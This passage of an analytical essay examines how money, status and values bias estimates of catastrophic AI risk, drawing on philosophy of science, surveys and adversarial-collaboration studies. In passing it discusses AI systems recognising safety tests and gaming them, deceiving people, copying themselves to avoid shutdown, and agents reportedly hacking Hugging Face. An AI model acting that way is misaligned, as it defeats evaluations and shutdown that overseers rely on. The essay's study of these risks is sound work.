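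Alexander adds that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". He has a point, because telling voters that a product may kill them makes a ban more likely. OpenAI also told the Associated Press that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which would be an expensive step to take for publicity. But companies sometimes adopt bad strategies, so a plan's foolishness is only modest evidence that nobody had it.

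### Whether one's own company reduces the risk

A person can sincerely believe that AI is very dangerous and still be biased about whether their own company makes matters worse. For Amodei, the convenient belief is that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. Karpf thinks that Amodei means what he says, but notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

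Alexander (2026) makes a serious argument for that belief in *Against SURA*. He criticises a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", which holds that safety-minded companies and their employees should stop work whatever their rivals do. He would prefer a global pause, but if that fails, he wants the companies that care most about safety to be as far ahead as possible when AI is close to superintelligence. They would then stop and use their lead for safety research. A company six months ahead could do this for about six months, then release its system just before a less careful rival caught up.

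In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that this plan is functionally the same as cruder calls for American dominance. Both start from the belief that "we are the good guys" and conclude that the good guys should accelerate. He objects that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and that this plan fails that test. If five developers each trust themselves more than the other four, all five will speed up. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason".

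A small bias matters far more to a decision about whether a company should keep developing AI than to an overall risk estimate. Suppose an executive wants only to minimise the chance of a catastrophe. On an unbiased reading of the evidence, that chance is 20% if the company continues and 18% if it stops.

| | If the company continues | If the company stops | What the executive does |
|---|---|---|---|
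| Unbiased estimates | 20% | 18% | Stops |
| Estimates with a small bias about the company | 17% | 18% | Continues |

The bias in the second row divides the odds by 1.2, the size Islam and Thaler measured, which is enough to reverse the decision. The executive could still sincerely warn of a risk of nearly one in five, and researchers who surveyed only overall estimates would notice nothing odd.

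Evidence also can't easily correct such a bias, because nobody can observe what would happen if Anthropic stopped. The case for continuing depends on how reckless the company's rivals are, how fast they would catch up and whether its example influences them. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. But he had sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had set out to make developers compete on safety and remained true to that vision.

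People can also have a motive to overestimate the risk. Someone who gave up a fortune by resigning has a motive to believe that staying would have done harm.

As a safeguard, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators desks at AI companies and the same kind of access as employees. They would own no shares in the company, so they should be better judges of whether it is being careful. Karpf asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply to work there, while evaluators on equal pay would depend on the same funders as the company. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He compares the evaluators instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited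 Enron.

### When the cause of a belief counts against it

The *genetic fallacy* is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he had worked out the structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemical knowledge, but other chemists could test the structure, and it was largely right. Similarly, pointing out that LeCun runs an AI company does not refute his arguments.

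The origin of a belief matters more when a listener has to rely on the speaker's judgement. If an engineer publishes a proof that an AI system can't escape from its test environment, anyone with the right training can check it, so her salary is irrelevant. If she says only that she feels confident after ten years in the field, her salary becomes relevant, because the listener has nothing else to check. Most estimates of AI risk combine public arguments with a good deal of private judgement about how much weight to give each one.

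The premise of a *debunking argument* is that a person would probably have held a belief whether or not it was true. If so, the fact that they hold it is little evidence either way. The argument avoids the genetic fallacy because it isn't meant to show that the belief is false.

Philosophers disagree about how far such arguments undermine a belief. In "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), Roger White discusses people who learn that they would have believed something else if they had grown up or studied elsewhere. An engineer might realise, for instance, that she would be much more worried about AI if her first job had been at an AI safety charity. White doubts that learning the cause of a belief is, by itself, much reason to doubt it. The engineer should be troubled instead that equally capable people disagree with her, or that her evidence is thin, and she could have known both without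 considering how her career shaped her view.

In "How Irrelevant Influences Bias Belief" (2015), Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures see a wish as more of a threat than an accident of education. The accident could have pushed the engineer either way, but a wish skews her weighing of the evidence towards a particular answer. She can't fix this just by looking at the evidence again, since the same wish may affect her second look. She should therefore become less confident even if her reasons still seem good to her.

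Both views seem right about different cases. Learning what caused a belief should lower a person's confidence in it to the extent that the cause would have produced the belief even if it were false, and that nothing independent has confirmed the belief since. A forecast of human extinction can't be independently confirmed in time to be useful, so the forecaster's motives continue to matter.

A biased estimate should be corrected in proportion to the size of the bias, but people who discover a motive often throw out the estimate altogether. If an executive puts the risk at 20% and wishful thinking has divided the odds by 1.2, the corrected estimate is about 23%.

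### What an insider's warning is worth

Listeners can use the likelihood ratio to work out how much a speaker's motive should change how they respond to testimony. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from AI is high, meaning above some agreed level, and then hears from someone who works at an AI company.

In one hypothetical case, insiders who warn about AI risk lose money and friends and gain nothing. They call the risk high 30% of the time when it is high and 5% of the time when it is low. In a second hypothetical case, warnings also attract investors or donations, and the figures rise to 50% and 25%.

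| What the insider says | Probability if the risk is high | Probability if the risk is low | Likelihood ratio | The listener's 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning, when warnings only cost | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| A reassurance, when warnings only cost | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 16% |
| A warning, when warnings also pay | 50% | 25% | 2 | 33% |
| A reassurance, when warnings also pay | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | 14% |

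When insiders can only lose by warning about AI risk, most will offer reassurance whether the risk is high or low, so their reassurance is very weak evidence. A warning is strong evidence, because an insider has little reason to give one unless the risk is high. If insiders can also gain from warnings, the warnings become much weaker evidence, but they would be worthless only if insiders gave them equally often whether the risk was high or low. So the critics who say that Anthropic profits from its warnings may be right, but that alone doesn't justify ignoring the warnings.

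Real warnings differ in how much the speaker stands to lose by giving them. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly because investors can sue them for leaving one out, so this warning is probably weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, and his lost shares make it hard to believe that he was lying for money. Amodei's essay falls between these two, because it might lose Anthropic some sales but might also win it favourable rules.

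His sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can be wrong. He also gained an audience. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. Nobody knows whether he wanted this audience, but status among people who fear AI can bias a person's judgment as any other personal interest can.

Large companies also have so many employees that at least one is likely to resign in alarm even if the risk is low. Anthropic has more than 5,000. If each of 5,000 employees had a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning in alarm when the risk was low, the probability of at least one such resignation would be over 99%, so a single resignation would be almost no evidence of danger. The number of resignations would be more informative. If the chance were 5 in 1,000 when the risk was high, one would expect about 25 resignations instead of 5. Alexander says that dozens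 of people have left AI companies to raise the alarm, but a proper comparison would also need to count people who left because they thought their colleagues were too worried.

A listener also can't multiply the ratios together as if the warnings were independent. Two independent warnings with a ratio of 6 each would have a combined ratio of 36. But Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and probably saw much of the same evidence, so if one of them misread it, the other may have too. Hubinger's agreement adds some evidence, especially since he still works there, but much less than another factor of 6.

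### Applying the test to oneself

In "Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)" (2015), Nathan Ballantyne warns against looking for bias only in one's opponents. He examines people who keep their own beliefs by deciding that those who disagree are biased. To do this reasonably, a person needs grounds for thinking that they are less biased than the people they dismiss. Such grounds are rarely good, because people notice bias in others much more easily than in themselves. A safety researcher who dismisses LeCun's lack of worry about AI risk because of his company has to consider how their own grants and friendships might bias them.

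Thomas Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) helps explain why these accusations rarely persuade anyone. Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from some standard of correctness, but people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about what the correct estimate is. Someone who thinks the true risk is 50% sees an industry full of wishful thinkers, while someone who thinks it is 0.01% sees a movement full of alarmists. Both are reasoning consistently from their own estimates. Karpf likewise notices that readers who already trust Amodei see responsible leadership in his essay, while readers who think he is a huckster see more evidence of that.

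Noticing one's own bias may not be enough to remove it. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people sometimes know they are favouring a belief for moral reasons and approve of doing so. An engineer may feel that loyalty requires her to believe the best of her colleagues, and a campaigner may feel that it would be wrong to look too hard for flaws in a warning when everyone's lives are at stake. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* raises the suspicion of bias about people who theorise about AI risk, who are as capable as anyone of caring about the truth and still being biased.

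Imagining the same evidence with the opposite conclusion does seem to help, as in the death penalty experiment that Kunda reviewed. Someone who dismisses Coxon as an attention-seeker could imagine a researcher who resigns from a safety charity, loses most of her friends and announces that the danger is tiny. Someone who admires Coxon could ask whether they would admire that researcher as much. Coxon and the imagined researcher would both have spoken against their own interests, so their sacrifices should count equally as evidence that they mean what they say.

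## How values enter an estimate of catastrophe

Someone whose money, job and friendships don't depend on AI still has values, and these can affect what they say about its dangers, which isn't always a mistake. People who say values drive a disagreement about AI risk could mean any of five things, only one of which is plainly an error.

| Where values enter | Example | Is it an error? |
|---|---|---|
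| Defining the catastrophe | Counting a permanent loss of freedom as well as extinction | No, if the person explains what they mean |
| Choosing which scenarios to examine | Studying terrorism and ignoring loss of control | Only if they treat the other scenarios as impossible |
| Placing the burden of proof | Treating AI as safe until someone shows otherwise | No, but it is a policy and not a discovery about AI |
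| Setting the evidence needed to act | Supporting a ban at a risk of 2%, or only at 20% | No |
| Shifting the probability | Lowering an estimate from 10% to 5% because a ban would be expensive | Yes |

The same people can look alarmed or calm about AI depending on how catastrophe is defined. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked American national security professionals about two outcomes. About a quarter thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of AI driving humanity extinct within 50 years below 1%. Choosing which of these outcomes to call "doom" is a value judgment, but the probability of the chosen outcome is a question of fact.

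Values also guide which dangers people study. Heather Douglas writes in *Values in Science* that philosophers never objected to this, but it can distort the results. In fields such as early primatology, she says, scientists gathered evidence carefully but still reached sexist conclusions because their assumptions kept them from thinking of other explanations. Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose an analyst who cares mostly about terrorism examines two ways that terrorists could use AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each a 1% chance. About 2% may be a fair estimate of the risk from those two plots, but an analyst who presents it as the whole risk from AI is assigning zero probability to everything they didn't study.

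### Whether scientists can leave values out

Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about how sure a scientist needs to be before accepting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, assumed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. He argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

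Rudner wondered how sure the builders of the first atomic bomb had insisted on being that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves how sure they needed to be.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined a scientist testing a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor might want to give the vaccine to children, and a vet to pet monkeys. The evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so if the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, one of the two gets the wrong advice. The scientist should give both the probability that the batch is safe and let each decide.

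Estimates of AI risk are already given as probabilities, as Jeffrey wanted. If a researcher puts the risk at 5%, a regulator who would tolerate 1% can try to stop development and an investor who would tolerate 10% can carry on. If the researcher only calls AI "safe enough", she has decided for both of them how much risk is acceptable.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so must still decide whether the evidence for that figure is good enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about a probability. But he admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how to get from evidence to a probability. That difficulty is severe for estimates of AI risk, which Hinton calls wild guesses.

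Rudner seems right that the stakes affect how long a researcher should keep checking an estimate before publishing it. But the stakes don't justify moving the estimate in the safer direction. Suppose someone believes the risk is 4% and would tolerate 5%. If she reports 8% to be safe and acts on that figure, she will stop when by her own values she should go ahead. Her 5% limit already reflected how terrible a catastrophe would be, so she has counted its severity twice. Her figure will also mislead anyone with a different limit who relies on it, because it includes caution they didn't ask for.

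### Proof of danger and proof of safety

Some people want proof that AI is dangerous before anyone restricts it, while others want proof that it is safe before anyone builds it. Suppose the first group requires 95% certainty of a catastrophe, and the second requires 99.9% certainty that there won't be one. If both groups care only about expected results, and stopping would remove the danger, we can infer from these standards how bad each group thinks it is to restrict safe AI compared with building dangerous AI.

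| Standard | Go ahead if the risk is below | What the standard implies |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of danger | 95% | Losing AI's benefits would be 19 times as bad as the catastrophe |
| Danger more likely than not | 50% | Both would be equally bad |
| Proof of safety | 0.1% | The catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as losing the benefits |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% can't prove that AI is dangerous or that it is safe, so what they do depends on which of the two they think has to be proved.

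Hardly anyone could defend a 95% standard of proof if the catastrophe is human extinction. People who ask for proof of danger usually worry that anyone can invent a frightening scenario, and that no technology would survive if its makers had to disprove them all. That is a good reason to give far-fetched scenarios a low probability, but not to ignore a danger one considers 10% likely. Demanding proof of safety also has drawbacks. If AI would cure diseases, people will die while researchers look for the proof, and 99.9% certainty may be unattainable for a technology this new.

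People can also agree about every test result and still disagree about whether they have enough evidence. Suppose an AI system passes 300 independent safety tests. Someone who wants proof of danger can fairly point out that the tests found none, while someone who wants proof of safety can reply that a system that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

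On Rudner's view, both demands involve a judgment about which mistake is worse, and anyone who makes either demand should admit that. Jeffrey would have researchers meet neither demand and just report their probability.

### Where Douglas draws the line

Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* largely agrees with Rudner but limits what values may do. They may determine how much evidence a person requires and which mistakes to tolerate. For example, emergency rooms accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. But values may not take the place of evidence, so wanting a claim to be true is not a reason to believe it.

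Philosophers describe this as a difference between *indirect* and *direct* roles for values. *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science* attributes to Douglas the rule that any value may influence scientific reasoning as long as its role is only indirect. An AI executive gives money an indirect role if she wants strong evidence before calling her system dangerous, because a false alarm would cost billions. She gives it a direct role if she concludes that the system is probably safe because a real danger would cost billions. Under the same rule, a campaigner can demand strong evidence of safety because extinction is irreversible, but cannot treat the horror of extinction as evidence that it will happen.

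Douglas also thinks Jeffrey's advice comes too late, because scientists make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which researchers examined slides of rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. The government may regulate dioxin too weakly if scientists count too many doubtful slides as healthy, or too strictly if they count too many as cancerous. Maine weakened its water standards partly because of an industry-funded re-examination.

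Safety researchers face the same problem when they classify records of AI systems' behavior. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 records show an obvious attempt to deceive someone and another 40 are ambiguous. A researcher who mainly fears false alarms may count only the 10 and report a rate of 1%, while one who mainly fears missing a danger may count all 50 and report 5%. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only one of the rates will get a distorted idea of how often the system deceives people. The researcher's values played an indirect role in sorting the records, and they have shifted the reader's probability. Publishing both rates would mostly solve this, in the spirit of Jeffrey's advice.

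Other philosophers have also found Douglas's line hard to apply. Kevin Elliott argues that it can be interpreted in two ways, both with weaknesses. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, because she thinks they can't avoid value judgments in practice. For instance, an adviser who estimates a risk at 2% to 20% may have to tell a minister whether it is "high". But there is more agreement on the most important point. *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* (2022) points out that the argument from inductive risk and the view it attacks both assume that values never help to determine what the evidence is.

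Someone who believes the risk is low because they want it to be can claim to be applying a high standard of proof. Asking for a probability is a good way to check. A person who sets a high standard because false alarms are harmful should be able to say, "I think the risk is about 10%, but I wouldn't support a ban below 30%." If they instead insist that the risk is close to zero because nobody has proved otherwise, they have confused a lack of proof with evidence of safety.

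### When a moral judgment changes beliefs about facts

In one version of the trolley problem, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Someone could consistently believe that pushing him would save the five and still be wrong. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) found that people tend to avoid this uncomfortable combination. In both artificial and real dilemmas, the more immoral they considered an act in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected it to do. The Cultural Cognition Project notes that the studies ranged from versions of the trolley problem to evidence about stem cell research.

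The psychologists call this tendency *moral coherence*. Ditto told Murdock, a writer for the University of California, that almost everybody who thinks torture is morally wrong also thinks it doesn't work. People could oppose torture even if doing so somewhat weakened national security, but Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* reports that the researchers consider such stances rare.

A correlation of this kind could arise even if values don't influence factual beliefs. People often call an act wrong because they expect it to do harm, and they may not manage to set the harm aside when a psychologist asks about the act "in itself". Experiments that change what people are thinking about provide better evidence. Barron, Becker and Huck ran a preregistered online experiment of this type with a nationally representative sample of more than 1,800 Americans. Thinking about values changed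 participants' factual beliefs in ways that depended on their politics, which helped to widen the gap between the two sides' beliefs.

Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What Is Right Is Right*, describe how moral views could shape factual beliefs over time. People come to see an issue in moral terms, construct factual-looking justifications for their position, and then have their beliefs reinforced by others. None of this work measured estimates of AI risk, but AI raises many moral issues. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to build a mind that could replace humanity may find it easy to believe that the attempt will end in disaster, while a person morally opposed to holding back science may readily believe that the danger is small and that regulation would fail anyway.

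A set of beliefs that all support the same policy is a warning sign that values may have influenced them. The case for pausing AI development depends on several largely separate questions: whether advanced AI would escape control, whether it would cure many diseases, whether a pause would give researchers enough time to make it safe and whether China would respect one. If the answers were independent and each had an even chance of favouring a pause, all four would fall on the same side one time in eight. When a person's answers all do, the evidence may happen to line up that way, but the person may also have based some of them on a moral judgment.

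### People who think the risk exceeds their own limit

The national security survey is a rare chance to compare people's estimates with their tolerance for risk. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, invited 350 people and got complete answers from 111, of whom 87% had worked for the US government. The survey had the support of the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence banned until scientists broadly agree it would be safe.

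Respondents estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and also said how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading the world in AI. About 35% set the limit below 1%, while 26% set it at 5% or more, including 12% who set it at 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

Both questions offered ranges instead of asking for exact figures, and 56 people gave a definite answer to both.

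| Estimate of the risk | Share of the 56 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range than their own limit | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range as their limit | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range than their limit | 39% | 22 |

The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), combines the top two rows to report that 61% put the risk at or above their threshold, but omits that the figure comes from only half the respondents. Including the nine people in the middle row also makes the result look more one-sided than it is. Someone whose estimate and limit were both between 1% and 5%, for example, might have put the risk at 2% and been willing to accept 4%. Without those nine people, the two sides are almost even. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write at one point that most experts put the risk *above* their own threshold, but only 45% did.

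The sample may also have overrepresented people who already worried about AI, because the institute found respondents through professional contacts and their recommendations. Even in a random sample of 56, the margin of error on the 61% would be about 13 points either way.

Still, about 25 experienced officials and specialists said the risk was greater than society should accept. If people always adjusted their beliefs to justify going ahead, hardly anyone who favoured American leadership in AI would say this. But some of the 25 may not have favoured it, and for them it would be convenient to give a high estimate of the risk and a low limit on how much society should accept.

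The correlation between people's estimates and their limits would be more informative than the shares in the table, which are consistent with any of three explanations. If people raise their limits to keep them above their estimates, the correlation should be positive. If dread of AI pushes estimates up and limits down, it should be negative. If people judge the two questions separately, it should be close to zero.

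Surveying the same people again would help. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that its survey closed in July, just before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The hack might be a good reason to raise an estimate, but it doesn't make American leadership in AI any more valuable. If people's limits rose along with their estimates, they would probably be raising them to avoid changing their minds about the policy.

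An estimate above the limit doesn't necessarily commit someone to stopping, either. Like an AI executive who expects rivals to build the same system anyway, an official may think that giving up the lead to China would make a catastrophe more likely. The survey asked about the total risk of a catastrophe, not how much the United States could reduce that risk by giving up the race.

### What the arguments are about

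If opponents in the debate disagreed mainly about values, we might expect their arguments to show it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) checked this in *Why They Disagree*, using episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to 2026. They had AI models break each guest's argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and sort them by type. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two people settled everything else.

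The models found 7,526 pairs of arguments whose conclusions contradicted each other. The table compares what the root disagreements were about with how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Present or past facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |
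| Definitions | about 4% | about 6% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of the disagreements. For example, a guest could accept that a chatbot makes people less lonely but deny that people should want that kind of connection.

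The method seems fairly reliable at extracting arguments. Two doctoral students checked 200 of them and accepted 196 without reservation. But the podcast's conversations tend to be technical, which may draw out technical disagreements. Guests also leave values unstated more often than any other type of premise, so the models had to infer about 42% of those values.

A more basic limitation is that the study covers only the reasons people give, and Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why people believe their premises. If moral coherence works as Liu and Ditto describe, people's values will often shape their forecasts. An optimist who dislikes regulation and predicts that AI will improve slowly would appear in the table only as someone with a different forecast. So the 11% measures how often people openly disagree about values, and values could influence far more of their beliefs than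 that.

The researchers also had no category for standards of evidence, although these may explain part of the disagreement. In the models' summaries, Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and LeCun concludes that people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures. Both could be true, just as airlines manage the risk of crashes without guaranteeing that no plane will ever crash. Their estimates are so far apart that the two men must disagree about the facts as well. But even if two listeners both thought the risk was 10%, one who wants a guarantee of safety could side with Yampolskiy, and one who wants proof of danger could side with LeCun.

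## Whether shared technical evidence brings estimates together

If people disagree about AI risk mainly because they disagree about the facts, better evidence should reduce the disagreement. Many proposals for managing AI rely on this hope. Companies would run the same safety tests and publish the results, and the risk estimates of rivals and critics would move closer together.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish the evidence behind their conclusions as well as the conclusions. She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. In her view, nobody can set safety standards yet because companies and outsiders have no shared understanding of how likely AI systems are to escape human control, or of how well each company's precautions work. If evaluators did publish their evidence, rival companies, which find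 it hard to share details privately for social and legal reasons, could copy and check each other's methods. Outside scientists, who gain much less from fast progress, could form their own views. She writes that a careful reader's interpretation of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack is "about as good as mine".

The difficulty is that two careful readers may not have the same interpretation.

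### How fair readers can move apart

Shared technical evidence may not bring people's estimates of AI risk together, because people rarely start with the same priors, and their priors include beliefs about what a piece of evidence means. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains Robert Aumann's proof that if perfectly rational people do start with the same priors, their estimates must be identical once they all know each other's estimates and know that they all know them.

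Suppose several people think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is unsafe. The system then passes a safety test. They agree that a safe system would pass this test 90% of the time and disagree only about how often an unsafe system would pass.

| What the reader believes about unsafe systems | How often they pass | Likelihood ratio in favour of safety | Chance the system is unsafe, after one pass | After five independent passes |
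|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test usually catches them | 20% | 4.5 | 5% | 0.01% |
| They recognise tests and behave well | 90% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| They take more care to pass than safe systems do | 99% | 0.91 | 22% | 29% |

None of the readers in the table is biased, yet they start in perfect agreement and end up about as far apart as LeCun and Hinton. The reader in the bottom row becomes more worried each time a system passes a test, because they expect an honest system to slip up occasionally. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, 2014) showed that people who follow Bayes' rule can move in opposite directions on the same evidence if they disagree about another fact that affects its meaning. In the table, that fact is whether AI systems can tell when someone is testing them.

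It is not settled whether shared technical evidence brings estimates together. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Cotra says that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught it to game them.

Evidence about the test itself might settle this disagreement, but more passes won't. Researchers could deliberately build 100 unsafe systems and count how many pass the test. If 30 did, everyone in the table would have reason to use a ratio of 3, and one pass would then bring all their estimates to about 8%. They would also have to agree that systems made unsafe on purpose resemble those that become unsafe by accident, but that is a narrower question than whether AI is dangerous.

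### Moving the same way without meeting

People given the same information usually move in the same direction. *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, reports a long series of survey experiments in which information about political subjects generally moved people on both sides the same way and by similar amounts, even when one side disliked it. In Islam's study, facts about Covid similarly raised students' sense of danger but didn't weaken the influence of the café voucher.

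This is good news about people's ability to learn, but it isn't *convergence*, which means that the gap between two estimates shrinks. Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 25%. If both read a warning with a likelihood ratio of 3, they move to 0.3% and 50%. The gap between them doubles even though both have tripled their odds. If they instead read equally strong evidence against the risk, they move to 0.03% and 10%, so the gap shrinks.

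Enough strong evidence would bring the two estimates together. After nine independent warnings of that strength, the person who started at 0.1% would be at 95% and the other at almost 100%. But by then there might be little time left to act on the agreement.

### When experts analyse the same data

Sharing raw data leaves people free to choose how to analyse it. George Borjas and Nate Breznau examined how researchers use this freedom in *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026). They used an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams first stated their own views on immigration policy, then received the same data and were asked whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes.

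The teams fitted 1,253 statistical models, and their estimates of immigration's effect on support for welfare ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support, while teams that opposed it tended to find that it reduced support. Participants who judged other teams' methods gave lower marks to the methods of teams with the strongest views.

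The researchers' politics weren't randomly assigned, so this doesn't prove that wishes caused the difference. Teams with different views on immigration may also have honestly disagreed about which method was best. Either way, experts given the same data reached different answers. Safety researchers have similar freedom in deciding which ambiguous records of an AI system's behaviour count as deception.

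### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The most thorough attempt to reconcile estimates of AI risk took place in spring 2023, when 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI worked together to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this *adversarial collaboration*.

Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, so AI salaries probably don't explain most of their low estimates. The concerned participants had the more obvious stake in the subject. They included AI safety researchers, and staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the project and also funds AI safety work, recommended many of them.

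Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read the case for concern and questioned experts from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, in which they tried to summarise each other's views and find questions whose answers might change their minds.

Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

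| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, but the discussions don't account for much of that. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

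Ignorance of the arguments doesn't explain the gap that remained. When each group was asked for the other side's best arguments, it gave much the same list as the other side did. This is better evidence than Field's experiment with five-minute readings, although being able to summarise an argument isn't quite the same as appreciating how strong it is.

The groups also looked for *cruxes*, events that would change their estimates if they happened by 2030. For each candidate, participants estimated the risk of catastrophe if the event happened, and the researchers calculated the risk their answers implied if it didn't. The table gives the group medians for some of the candidates.

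| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
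| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 24% | 0.12% | 0.1% |

Whether AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown was among the best shared cruxes. Discovering that it could would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

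Part of the reason is that someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect, on average, to change their mind in a particular direction. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that they will ever put it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics who thought they would probably see alarming evidence by 2030 would already need to have higher estimates.

The groups may also have been picturing different events. When asked how they would react if an AI resisted shutdown, a worried participant might imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine an incident that only technically counted. LeCun and Christiano interpreted real incidents just as differently in 2026.

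People may also misjudge what would change their minds. In 2023, the typical participant in either group gave AI at most a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030 and thought that success would hardly matter to the risk. After AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in 2026, Christiano cited these as one of his reasons for alarm. Asking the same 22 people for their estimates again would be an easy way to find out whether the events of the past three years have changed their minds.

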